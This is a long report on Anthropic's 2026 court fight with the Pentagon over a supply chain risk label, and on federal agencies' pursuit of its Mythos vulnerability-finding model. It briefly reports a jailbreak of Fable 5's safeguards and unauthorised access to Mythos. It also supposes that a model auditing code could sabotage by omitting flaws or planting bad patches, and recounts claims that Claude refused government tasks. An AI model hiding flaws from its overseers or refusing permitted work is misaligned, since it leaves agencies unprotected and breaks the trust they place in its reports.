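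This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose suppliers it trusts and act on suspicion when it does so. Judge Lin did not take that choice away. The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude on 27 February simply because Hegseth disliked relying on Amodei. But the argument is much weaker as a defence of the rest of what Hegseth and Trump did. A general's doubts about a supplier do not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it to answer customers' questions.

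The criticism is strongest where the two issues overlap, in systems that other companies build for the military. There the Pentagon may need a formal power to exclude a supplier, and may have to use it before it can prove anything. The problem with Thayer's argument is that Section 3252 does not cover every kind of operational risk. Congress tied it to sabotage by an adversary, and a risk that exists "even without an intent to sabotage" does not clearly fit that description. Section 4713 does not mention an adversary, so the same argument had a better chance in Washington.

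## Why did the Washington appeals court uphold the exclusion?

Two of the three appeals judges decided that Section 4713 covers any supplier that builds a product to refuse certain tasks, whatever the supplier's reasons. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the Pentagon had little left to prove. The third judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage and deception, and that a company that announces its limits in advance is doing neither.

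The case began in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which ranks just below the Supreme Court. Congress gave that court sole authority to hear challenges under Section 4713, so no trial judge had examined the evidence first.

### The order of 8 April

On 11 March Anthropic asked the court to suspend the designation until it decided the case. Anthropic warned that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. According to Clearinghouse, the company also pointed out that the Pentagon was forbidding other contractors to use Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

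Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to stay the designation on 8 April. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm that a later victory could not undo, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

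The balance was probably closer than that wording suggests. A suspension would not have made the Pentagon use Claude, and the military was still relying on it in the war with Iran. But a suspension would have limited what the Pentagon could demand of its contractors during the fighting, and judges are usually reluctant to do that on an emergency motion.

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported, but the victory was only provisional. The judges expedited the case, with a hearing six weeks later. The docket records no dissent from Henderson, who later concluded that Hegseth had no authority for the designation, so the April vote did not reliably show what each judge thought of the law.

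### The hearing of 19 May

Each side had 15 minutes to argue. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, pressed Anthropic's lawyer hard and asked whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department". According to Courthouse News, she thought Congress had aimed the law at hostile nations and other bad actors, and that Anthropic did not seem to be one. The judges eventually split, though Republican presidents had appointed all three.

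According to Courthouse News, the Pentagon also claimed that Claude had already refused some tasks for the Pentagon itself, as well as for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This claim had played little part in California. Refusals inside the military would be more relevant than the health agency's trouble with the commercial version, but how much they mattered would depend on what the users had asked for and whether Anthropic had fixed the problem.

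### How the majority read the law

The dispute over Section 4713 centred on the verbs "manipulate" and "deny". The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to "deny" or disrupt its function. In the opinion of 25 September, which Rao joined, Katsas gave both verbs neutral dictionary meanings. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". These definitions appear in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

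With those meanings in place, the rest follows quickly:

1. "Any person" includes an American company with no ties to an enemy.
2. Anthropic controls Claude's design through training, so it "manipulates" the product.
3. The training makes Claude decline some tasks, so it "denies" a function.
4. Neither verb requires a bad motive.
5. Using Claude in Pentagon systems therefore carries a supply chain risk as the law defines it.

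Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Suppose a company makes small drones with software that stops them flying near airports, and says so on the box. If the Army buys some, then on the majority's reading there is a supply chain risk, because the manufacturer designed the drones to deny a function, even though the Army knew about the limit when it ordered them. The Army might reasonably want different drones, since it may need to fly near an airport, but most people would be surprised to hear that the manufacturer was a threat to national security.

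The majority's reading has some support in the text. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", and it wrote "any person" where the older military law has "an adversary". A judge who reads the text literally could reasonably infer that Congress wanted the 2018 law to apply more broadly.

The majority's definition of manipulation is so broad that it covers nearly everyone who sells AI. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse certain requests, so under this definition they manipulate their products just as Anthropic does. The definition therefore does not explain why Hegseth excluded Anthropic in particular, and the majority had to rely on his judgement for that.

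### What counted as "ample support"

Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its finding of risk. He gave three main grounds in the opinion, which is in Clearinghouse's case file. First, Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Second, those restrictions had stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Third, a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

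Much of the evidence for the first ground came from Anthropic. Katsas cited the company's measures to keep Claude from helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. He also cited its co-founder Jared Kaplan, who had said that training on Claude's constitution makes the model follow principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written that the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic publishes such statements to show that it takes safety seriously, but Katsas used them as evidence that it shapes what Claude will and won't do.

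This also let the government avoid its worst technical problem. After the April order, the law firm Jones Walker had pointed out that if the appeals court read the record as Judge Lin had, the technical case for the Section 4713 designation would fail too. Anthropic told the appeals judges that it had no back door or remote switch. Katsas replied that Anthropic did not need one, because it shapes each new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The point is correct as far as it goes, since a military that wants up-to-date models has to keep accepting new ones, and each new one reflects its maker's choices.

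Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing over contract limits on how Claude could be used, which do not affect how the model behaves. Reuters quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The limits could cause such a failure only if Anthropic trained them into a later version of Claude and the Pentagon installed that version without noticing. The majority could still treat this as a risk without proof that Anthropic planned it, because the law is concerned only with what someone "may" do.

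The dispute over the military operation was supposed to fill that gap. Michael had written that the executive's question to a contractor "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and in California Judge Lin had found that the record did not show what the executive was worried about. The majority did not need to know what the worry was, because if the question left the Pentagon unsure about its supplier, that uncertainty itself helped support Hegseth's decision.

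### Deference and the "clean break"

The majority gave Hegseth "more deference" because his decision involved "assessments of national security". According to Clearinghouse, Katsas treated weighing a new technology's risks as part of the Secretary's responsibility. The judges asked whether Hegseth had stayed within his powers and had a reasonable basis for acting, so they could uphold the exclusion without agreeing with him.

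The judges decided that the law let Hegseth exclude Anthropic. Citing their ruling in support of his June post does not show that the exclusion has worked out well for the military, which is a separate question. He also could not have been relying in March on events after 13 June.

The court also deferred to Hegseth on whether the Pentagon could have taken narrower measures. Section 4713 requires an official to find that less intrusive measures are "not reasonably available". The Pentagon might, for example, have kept the versions of Claude it had already tested and rejected later ones, or banned the model from weapons while letting contractors use it for office work. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break", because examining contractors' uses one by one would bring "delay, expense, and uncertainty".

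Congress wrote "reasonably", which leaves room to consider cost and delay. But a total ban is almost always quicker and simpler than a partial one. If simplicity is enough, an official can nearly always reject narrower measures, and the requirement has little effect. This matters more because the majority had already read the definition of risk so broadly. The drone manufacturer would meet the definition, and the Army could then skip a partial remedy by saying that sorting out safe uses takes time.

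### Notice after the decision

Hegseth had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that Section 4713 normally requires. The majority held that any mistake in doing so was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic answered them, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his mind. Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", so it could not show that an earlier chance to object would have helped.

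This reasoning is somewhat circular. An official who hears objections only after deciding has a strong incentive to confirm the decision, especially if he has defended it in public. If courts treat his refusal to reverse it as proof that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, agencies have little reason to hold one. However, Hegseth did take account of Anthropic's main technical point in his June letter, and he reached the same result.

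Anthropic also argued that the lack of notice violated the Fifth Amendment. The majority disagreed, holding that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear from the company afterwards. That urgency is hard to reconcile with a 180-day removal period, unless the Pentagon was in a hurry only to keep out new versions of Claude, and a much smaller emergency measure would have done that.

### Why the majority saw no retaliation

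Katsas agreed with Anthropic that the First Amendment protects its advocacy on AI safety, and that exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain was a serious enough penalty to support a free speech claim. But he could "discern no causal connection between the two".

His reasoning, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long article calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only after the talks failed in late February.

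Katsas wrote that rhetoric like the insults in Hegseth's post of 27 February "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the government has acted lawfully. He considered the dispute essentially "contractual", and he also thought the post supported the government, because in it Hegseth had called Anthropic's behaviour a "textbook case of how not to do business" and repeated his demand for access for every lawful purpose.

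The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general advocacy did not provoke the exclusion. It is less helpful in showing whether the refusal or the publicity did, because Amodei's final refusal was itself a public statement. Officials would have acted on the same day whether they were angry about the contract or about being defied in public. In the passage Reason reprints, Katsas discusses Hegseth's post but not Michael's complaint, in the 2 March memo, that Anthropic had become hostile "through the press". Judge Lin had found that complaint especially telling.

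### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation to the same sentence and reached the opposite result. She argued mainly that a word in a list takes some of its meaning from the words around it. Congress put "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" and linked it to them with "otherwise", so she took it to mean similar conduct, which she described as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

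The word "otherwise" does seem to help her. If someone tells a child not to hit, kick or otherwise hurt the dog, "otherwise hurt" covers biting but not a necessary injection at the vet's. Similarly, "or otherwise manipulate", coming after "sabotage", suggests other underhand ways of interfering with a product, and a published usage policy does not naturally fit among them.

By CCIA's account, she also drew on the 2018 law's legislative history to conclude that Congress was responding to "nefarious actors" who might corrupt the government's technology. Kevin Frazier makes a similar criticism of the majority in his Lawfare article *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026). He objects that the judges used a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats.

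Henderson wrote that under the majority's reading, which she called a "sterilized definition", a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon dislikes poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Any supplier that replaced Anthropic would have to accept "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

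Her concern about replacements is practical. The Pentagon has so far tolerated OpenAI's limits, but it had also tolerated Anthropic's for years. After the ruling, the next supplier that disagrees with the Pentagon will know that the department can threaten more than the loss of a contract.

Henderson's reading of the law seems to cover the danger that Harlow raised in California, a supplier that adds a guardrail without disclosing it, because the company would be deceiving its customer on purpose, whatever its deeper motives. The two readings differ mainly over limits that a supplier states openly, which the Pentagon can deal with by negotiating or buying elsewhere.

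The case is harder when a supplier states some limits openly but might later add secret ones, as the government said it feared. Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would need some reason to expect deception, and Anthropic's openness about its limits was evidence against it.

The dissenting judge thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether Hegseth had also violated the First Amendment. The vote on free speech was therefore effectively two to none, and her dissent gives Anthropic no direct support on that issue.

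### Why two courts disagreed on nearly the same facts

The appeals court upheld the exclusion mainly because the government had to prove less in Washington than it did before Judge Lin. Lin began her August ruling by calling the government's record "slim", and a month later the appeals judges found "ample support" in much the same material. Before Lin, the government had to show that Anthropic might be an adversary planning sabotage, and it had hardly any evidence of hostile intent. In Washington it had to show that Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, which it could do by quoting the company's own statements.

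Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of Section 3252. But some differences between the two rulings are unrelated to wording.

| Question | Judge Lin, August | Appeals court majority, September | Do they really conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an open restriction be a supply chain risk? | No, Section 3252 is about covert sabotage | Yes, under Section 4713 motive is irrelevant | No, the laws differ |
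| Was there enough evidence? | No fact linked hard bargaining to sabotage | Trained limits and past refusals were enough | Only partly, since the government had less to prove |
| Could Hegseth rule out narrower measures? | She saw no sign that he had considered any | A "clean break" was reasonable | Yes, both laws require the same finding |
| Could notice wait until after the decision? | No, the Pentagon was not acting in an emergency | Yes, the need for speed justified it | Yes, on the Fifth Amendment |
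| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term | Yes |

The courts' most important disagreement is over speech. Both had Hegseth's post and Michael's memo, and knew that Anthropic's restrictions and advocacy were years old. Lin thought what changed in February was the publicity, while Katsas thought it was Anthropic's final refusal of a term that the Pentagon considered essential.

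The burden of proof may partly explain this. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, whereas Lin put much of the burden on the government. When officials have mixed motives and the evidence is ambiguous, the side with the burden often loses.

The two courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin's case included Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings, neither of which makes much sense as a response to a failed contract negotiation. The appeals judges were reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, the measure that most resembles an ordinary customer's decision. The majority's explanation is plausible for that measure alone, and the ultimatum of 24 February supports it, but it explains much less well why the government also targeted Anthropic's business elsewhere. The two rulings still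 conflict, because Lin also found the Pentagon's designation under Section 3252 retaliatory, and Hegseth signed both designations for the same reasons.

The courts also differed in how much they trusted the Pentagon. Lin required a fact linking Anthropic's behaviour to the predicted risk, while the majority let Hegseth draw that link himself. Judges have long disagreed about this, and neither position is unusual. But deference is more dangerous when the statute is broad, because fewer other limits restrain an official who misuses it.

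### Objections to the ruling, and a defence

CCIA's main objection is that the ruling treats ordinary licensing terms as malicious interference. Software companies routinely restrict how customers use their products. Burke Kappler of CCIA's litigation centre argued that the court had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism" for federal purchasing, and that working with the military would now be riskier for technology companies.

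CCIA speaks for companies that sell technology, so it has an interest in keeping its members' terms enforceable, but its worry is reasonable. A company with a large commercial business can survive losing one Pentagon contract, but an official label as a security risk may frighten its other customers. Some companies might respond by dropping safeguards that the Pentagon dislikes. Others might not sell to the Pentagon at all, which would leave the military with fewer suppliers, one of Michael's own complaints in January.

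Defenders of the ruling emphasise the military's freedom to choose its suppliers. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) reads the decision as confirming Hegseth's central point, that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic never denied this point, which is surely right.

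A better defence is that copies of Claude would remain inside other companies' products after the Pentagon ended its own contract with Anthropic. Section 4713 lets the Pentagon remove them all at once, and on this view the label is just what the law requires for using that power. The ruling would probably seem far less alarming if Congress had given the power a duller name, such as "supplier exclusion".

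The name does matter, however, because readers will draw conclusions from it. Hegseth announced the designation as a matter of national security and accused Anthropic of betrayal in the same post. Few readers would have guessed that a company with noble intentions could qualify for the designation, which was the court's eventual view.

### Where the litigation stands

Only the Section 4713 designation still has legal force, because Judge Lin cancelled the other in August. The Pentagon can therefore still refuse Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor and keep Claude out of work done under its contracts. The September ruling gives the Pentagon no power over civilian agencies or over what contractors do for their other customers.

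On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court ("en banc"). It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also objects to the skipped notice, and says the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Judge Lin's decision. The conflict with Judge Lin's decision is probably the weakest ground, since an appeals court does not have to follow a trial judge in California. The Pentagon declined to comment.

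Appeals courts grant few requests of this kind, but Anthropic may have a better chance than most. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that the full court is willing to overrule its own judges on presidential power. Henderson's dissent gives it a narrow way to do so without ruling on free speech.

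The government appealed Judge Lin's March injunction in the California case to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, which would also hear any appeal from her August ruling. The Ninth Circuit cannot remove the remaining designation, because it cannot review action under Section 4713. But if it agreed with Lin that the government had punished Anthropic's speech, two appeals courts would disagree about the motive for a single decision, and the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to step in. WIRED noted after the September ruling that both cases could take years.

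If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would lose its special power to exclude Anthropic from other firms' contracts, but Hegseth could still decline to buy Claude.

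## Why did other federal agencies want Mythos, and what were they told?

Agency technology chiefs wanted Mythos because it could find security flaws in their systems before spies or criminals did. In April the White House told them to expect details within weeks. In June many were still waiting for instructions, and some could not get the model at all.

### What Mythos does for a defender

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading private files or taking over a machine. Agencies run more code than human testers can examine. Mythos can examine far more of it than they can, identifying weaknesses and how an attacker might exploit them. People then have to confirm each finding, write a fix and install it.

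An attacker could use the same list of flaws to break in, so it matters who gets the list first. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) notes that hackers working for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could use such models to speed up their operations.

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes a federal security team that used Mythos to find and patch a flaw that would have let an intruder take over a critical production system. The work took about two days, and human testers had missed the flaw a month earlier. Anthropic picked the example and did not name the agency, so the case is weak evidence of how often Mythos beats a human test. But it helps explain why a chief information officer (CIO), who is responsible for an agency's computer systems, would want to try Mythos.

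Anthropic thought Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. From 7 April it gave the model to about 40 organisations, 12 of which it named, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Most used it to search their own systems for flaws. An Anthropic official told Axios that this was a chance to give "a shot in the arm to defense" after years in which attackers had the advantage (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). The company had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. The official would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon.

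According to a California government bulletin, Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, Reuters reported on 22 April that unauthorised users had got around the restrictions and reached the model through another company's systems. Anthropic said it had cut them off.

Because of Glasswing, an agency needed Anthropic's approval to use Mythos and could not buy it like an ordinary software licence. In practice, it usually needed the White House to agree as well.

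### The White House changes course

In mid-April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, wrote to Cabinet departments that the administration was preparing safeguards so that agencies could use a modified version of Mythos. He promised more information "in the coming weeks" but gave no timetable or list of agencies, according to *White House moves to deploy Mythos amid legal feud with Anthropic*. But after the press reported the message, a spokesperson for the Office of Management and Budget, where Barbaccia works, said the office was not giving agencies access to anything and planned no change of policy, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

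On 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House. Bessent's department had dropped Anthropic's products in March. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). People familiar with the meeting expected the next steps to concern departments other than the Pentagon, so the White House seems to have been willing to repair relations with Anthropic without resolving Hegseth's dispute with the company.

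Two sources told Axios, in *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, was already using Mythos Preview, the version released in April. One of them said that others in the department were using it too. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, which defends the government's civilian networks, did not have access.

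The NSA might have had permission to use Mythos, because Davies's removal order allowed exemptions. In April the agency could have argued that nothing else matched Mythos, but Axios did not report whether the NSA had asked for one.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the NSA, said publicly that he did not think the risk label was accurate. According to Government Executive (2026), he was also uncomfortable that the government was leaving "part of our nation's capability" unused. Nakasone sits on the board of OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic.

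### The guidance that never seems to have appeared

On 29 April, Axios reported in *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and adopt new models, including Mythos. A source called the effort a way to "save face and bring em back in." Officials had invited companies to "table reads", meetings to go through possible wording together.

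Axios reported that the guidance might also reverse an Office of Management and Budget directive against using Anthropic, although Wiley Rein had found no such general instructions in early April.

The designation did not bind civilian agencies, and the injunction had suspended Trump's directive, so on paper they did not need a way around the designation to deal with Anthropic. But the president had publicly told every agency to drop the company, and the government was appealing against the injunction. If the politics or the court order changed, written guidance would have protected a CIO who had signed up with Anthropic.

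The White House appears never to have published it. On 1 May no draft was final, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, and six weeks later agency officials were still complaining that they had heard nothing. By then Trump had signed an executive order encouraging developers to submit powerful new models for government review before release and, on 5 June, a memorandum to speed up the use of advanced AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Neither seems to have given civilian CIOs the instructions they wanted.

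Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that when the government makes policy through a contract, the agency that negotiates it in effect decides for everybody. Other agencies then look for exceptions, she said, because they don't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon."

Hegseth was still hostile to Anthropic, telling Congress on 30 April, the day after the news of the draft, that it was "run by an ideological lunatic". On 19 May government lawyers defended the designation before the Washington appeals court while officials elsewhere in the government were trying to work out how to adopt Mythos. Axios called this "an awkward needle to thread" in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

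### What agency officials said in June

Three days before Hegseth's post, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described the wait from inside the agencies. The story was written for Nextgov/FCW, which covers government technology, and also ran in Defense One as *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. It relied on five unnamed sources.

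Most of the complaints concerned the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. The first source spoke of "tremendous frustration" and said the office had largely stopped agency technology leaders from making their own decisions about AI models, while giving much of its attention to talks with industry. Many CIOs were "arbitrarily blocked" from tools that private companies were using, and there was a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic.

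The second source said "Nobody briefed us" on Mythos. A third, who had spoken with at least three CIOs, said the CIOs knew they could not wait for access. They were asking companies to tell them about new flaws sooner and trying to install fixes faster and with more automation.

The fourth source was more cautious, saying that access to Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet" because an agency would still have to check what the model found and decide what to do about it. Suppose Mythos finds 500 possible flaws in a benefits system. Some will be false alarms, and others may be real but impossible for an outsider to reach. Fixing the rest could mean taking the system offline while people are waiting for payments. An agency with too few engineers might therefore gain little security from the findings. The same source said that some CIOs were less eager than others, and that the cyber director's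 office had itself lobbied for wider access in some cases.

Some officials had no access to Mythos and wanted to know why, while others wanted instructions for scanning their networks. It is unclear how many of them disliked the exclusion of Anthropic itself, since a CIO might be annoyed by the silence and still have no opinion about Hegseth's designation.

The "general prohibition" is the most serious allegation, and only one of the five made it. Other evidence suggests any such ban was loose. Anthropic briefed federal CIOs on Mythos in early May. The Federal Communications Commission ordered ordinary Claude through a reseller that month and again in July, according to contract records cited in *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (Alder, 2026). CISA received full access to Mythos Preview at about the time the story appeared. The prohibition may have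 been an informal instruction that covered only Mythos, or one that only some agencies heard.

The source's account would matter legally if officials were orally enforcing Trump's February order, which the injunction barred agencies from carrying out. But officials could have had lawful reasons to hold agencies back, such as the danger of spreading a powerful hacking tool before anyone had agreed how to protect it. The cyber director's office did not respond to the reporters' questions.

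### Was the White House "slapped down"?

Defense One's editors wrote above the story that the White House had been "slapped down for its attempt to ban Anthropic products", a phrase that is not in the summary on the Nextgov/FCW version. The phrase fairly describes what happened to Trump's directive, which Judge Lin had blocked across the government.

An editor's note in the article is less accurate. It mentions both Hegseth's designation and Trump's directive, and says a judge had ruled "these actions 'arbitrary and capricious.'" Lin's ruling was still preliminary in June, and even in August she applied that standard to Hegseth's decision, not to Trump's directive.

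The note also leaves out the second designation, under Section 4713, which was still in force. Someone who read only the note might have thought the courts had cleared the company completely. The omission hardly mattered for the civilian officials in the story, since the second designation did not bind them.

By 10 June, no published order barred the CIOs of civilian agencies from working with Anthropic. The obstacles were the limited number of places in Glasswing and a White House office that would not say what it wanted.

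### Does wanting Mythos contradict the risk finding?

Critics of the designation argue that if officials really believed Anthropic might sabotage its software, they would not let its most powerful hacking model search government systems for weaknesses. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California took this view in August. She noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts", and counted this among the evidence against a genuine fear of sabotage. Tillipman also told Alder that the government's statements were contradictory.

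Emil Michael, who had written the risk memo, gave the Pentagon's answer at a Politico conference, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO says Anthropic won’t be DOD vendor*. He said Anthropic would not supply his department, which had just reached agreements with eight other companies. But he called Mythos a "national security moment" and said the whole government had to look at what it could do. He described finding and patching vulnerabilities as "sort of a different category" and said the government would use OpenAI's new cybersecurity model in the same way.

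This argument has some merit. If Mythos refuses to examine a tax database, the agency notices and can try another model. If it reports a flaw that isn't there, an engineer loses an afternoon. But a commander who depends on Claude to sort through intelligence during an attack may have no time to check its work and no substitute ready. Someone could sensibly accept a supplier for checking databases and still reject it for use during an attack.

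But that reply works best against the fear that Claude might refuse an order, and Michael also warned in his memo of hidden, deliberate sabotage. A code audit would give a model a good opportunity for that. It could report 99 flaws and omit the hundredth, or suggest a patch that created a new one. Engineers can inspect a patch, but they can't easily tell whether the model has left out a flaw. An official who took the sabotage theory literally should have worried about using Mythos on the tax database at all.

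Michael's distinction also weakens the case for such a broad designation. If scanning for flaws is a different category from fighting, the Pentagon could have banned Claude from combat systems in March and kept it for security work. The appeals court later accepted that sorting out individual uses would be slow and costly, but Michael had distinguished at least one of them in brief remarks at a conference.

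CISA answers to the Department of Homeland Security and took no part in Hegseth's finding, so its interest in the model shows that other officials disagreed with him or cared more about their own networks than about his dispute, not that he was insincere. The White House's change of heart is harder to explain, because Trump had written in February that "We don't need it, we don't want it". The arrival of a much stronger model in April was a reasonable excuse for changing one's mind about needing it, but it did not make Anthropic more trustworthy.

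The NSA is the most awkward case for the Pentagon because it falls under the designation and handles some of the government's most secret work. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes the model's reported use in planning cyberattacks, which goes well beyond patching. Planning an attack on a foreign network is much closer to the operations Michael was worried about than searching a civilian database for bugs. It differs from relying on a model in the middle of a battle, though, because people can review a plan before they act on it.

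The designation may eventually have reduced the NSA's access to Anthropic's models. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 June that some of the agency's offices could no longer use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It is hard to tell whether the designation was the cause, because Anthropic had withdrawn Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with the export-control order.

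Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had a more practical concern. He told the same conference as Michael that a long conflict with Anthropic could become "a massive liability" for national security, and he wanted the government to cultivate the maker of "this remarkable new technology". His argument is about the harm of excluding Anthropic, so it would hold even if Hegseth's distrust were justified.

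### What access agencies had by late 2026

When CISA's full access to Mythos Preview became public in mid-June, the cyber director's office had still not set clear limits on how the agency should use the model. By early July, a CISA team that tests other agencies' security was using the model to scan collections of government code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a Reuters story. Two sources said the audits had already found many vulnerabilities, but Reuters could not establish how serious they were.

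On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. They included government agencies as well as companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). In September Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day Michael insisted in a post that the designation still stood.

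Agencies outside the Pentagon had mostly sided with Lutnick by then. The Energy Department's chief technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude. At a conference on 9 September, Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's new head of public sector business, announced that the company's latest general model, Fable 5.1, was available on Claude for Government. That service is approved for the most sensitive unclassified work. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that Carlson also promised Mythos for classified systems. She said some organisations were "not yet prepared" for everything the models could do, much as the fourth source had said in June.

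On 27 October the General Services Administration, which had suspended Anthropic's models within hours of Trump's post, signed a new agreement with the company. Agencies get 40% off Claude and pay only for what they use, with no minimum spend. The old deal cost $1 per user, so the discount may still leave many with larger bills. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, wrote that Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon appeared solid, and pointed to a contract that the Department of Health and Human Services had awarded it without competition. That department had told its staff in March that it would disable Claude.

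Anthropic says about 500 federal, state and local bodies now use Claude, and that use by federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. The figures cover all its models, and many agencies had barely used them before. Civilian departments could order ordinary Claude through the government's purchasing catalogue, but far fewer bodies had Mythos, which remained limited to selected security teams.

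## Why did the government restrict Anthropic's newest models on 12 June?

The Commerce Department acted after officials learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials apparently feared that foreign users could get hacking help that Anthropic had meant to block. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain this in his letter to the company, so the explanation comes from later statements and press reports.

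### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, tested Fable 5 that week, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. The government heard about it almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

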